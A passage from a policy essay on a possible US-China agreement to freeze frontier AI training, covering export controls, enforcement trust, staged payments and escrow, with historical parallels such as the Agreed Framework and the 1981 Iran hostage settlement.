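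The argument about self-sufficiency is weaker than it used to be. Rhodium Group judges that the 2022 controls greatly sped up China's effort to make its own chips. But Bresnick, who favors strict controls, argues that new restrictions would add little to that effort because Beijing already assumes that Washington could cut it off at any time. The H200 episode partly supports him, since an offer of better chips did not make Beijing abandon its plans. By the same reasoning, looser controls would not make China dependent again. Rhodium Group adds that if Washington relaxes its rules whenever Chinese chips improve, it gives Beijing another reason to improve them.

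The damage to trust is a bigger problem for co-enforcement than for a simple freeze, because a China that had signed under pressure could obey every rule at home and still be a poor enforcer abroad. Inspectors can check whether it has switched off its own training runs, but they can't easily check whether it is doing its best to find a hidden data center in a partner country, or whether it is quietly telling that partner what the Americans know.

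Washington could also combine the two approaches by keeping its controls until a deal is reached and relaxing them as part of it. That would preserve its leverage without requiring trust in advance. But Beijing would have to believe that Washington would relax them, and no one can offer China relief from controls that Congress has made permanent.

### Paying in stages

The timing of a payment affects whether each side keeps its word. Suppose the freeze in the original example lasts ten years, with its costs and benefits spread evenly over that time. Without a payment, China's utility is −0.2 a year. If the United States pays the whole 0.4 at the start, China gains 2 in utility at once and then loses 0.2 every year it stays, so it should take the payment and leave. If the payment comes at the end, China has to bear ten years of losses with only a promise of payment. If the United States pays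 0.04 a year, China breaks even every year, and neither side can lose more than one year's installment if the other leaves.

The Agreed Framework had such a sequence, but its stages were too far apart. North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about its past plutonium production before it received the key nuclear parts for the new reactors, and it would finish dismantling its old reactors only when the new ones were complete. Eight years after the signing, the most valuable exchanges had not yet happened, so both governments had made concessions without getting most of what they wanted. Japan, by contrast, got the ban on new Pacific bases from the start.

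For AI, the early stages could use steps that each side can see and quickly undo. The United States could halt its largest training runs and license a first batch of advanced chips for inspected data centers in China, while China opened its large clusters to inspectors. Another batch could follow each successful inspection. Chipmaking machines and copies of models would come late, if at all, because nobody could take them back.

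Escrow can help when neither side wants to go first. A third party holds the payment and releases it once the recipient has done what it promised. In January 1981 the United States and Iran, which had broken off relations, used escrow to end the hostage crisis. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the money after confirming that the 52 American hostages had left Iran.

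Money is easy to hold in escrow because the holder gains little from having it for a few days. But a country that stored half a million advanced chips for years could plug them in and become the kind of third party that the freeze was supposed to stop. The chips could be made to require a license from both governments to run, but then the security would come from the license requirement rather than from the country holding them.

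Aarne and Petrie considered a similar arrangement for models, in which chips would not run a new model until its developer had shared it with the other side. They think this would be technically difficult without a trusted third party to act as escrow provider. More likely, governments would expect each other to share their models, and would respond in other ways if one didn't.

No payment schedule can fully satisfy both countries. China wants payments that Washington can't stop, because it fears that a later president will stop them, but Washington wants to be able to stop them if China cheats. A model that runs privately on secure Chinese chips and can't be withdrawn would meet only China's demand, while monthly chip licenses would meet only Washington's. Small installments reduce what either side can lose, and a joint body could decide when a violation justified stopping them. But if that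 body acts by consensus, China could veto a finding that it had cheated.
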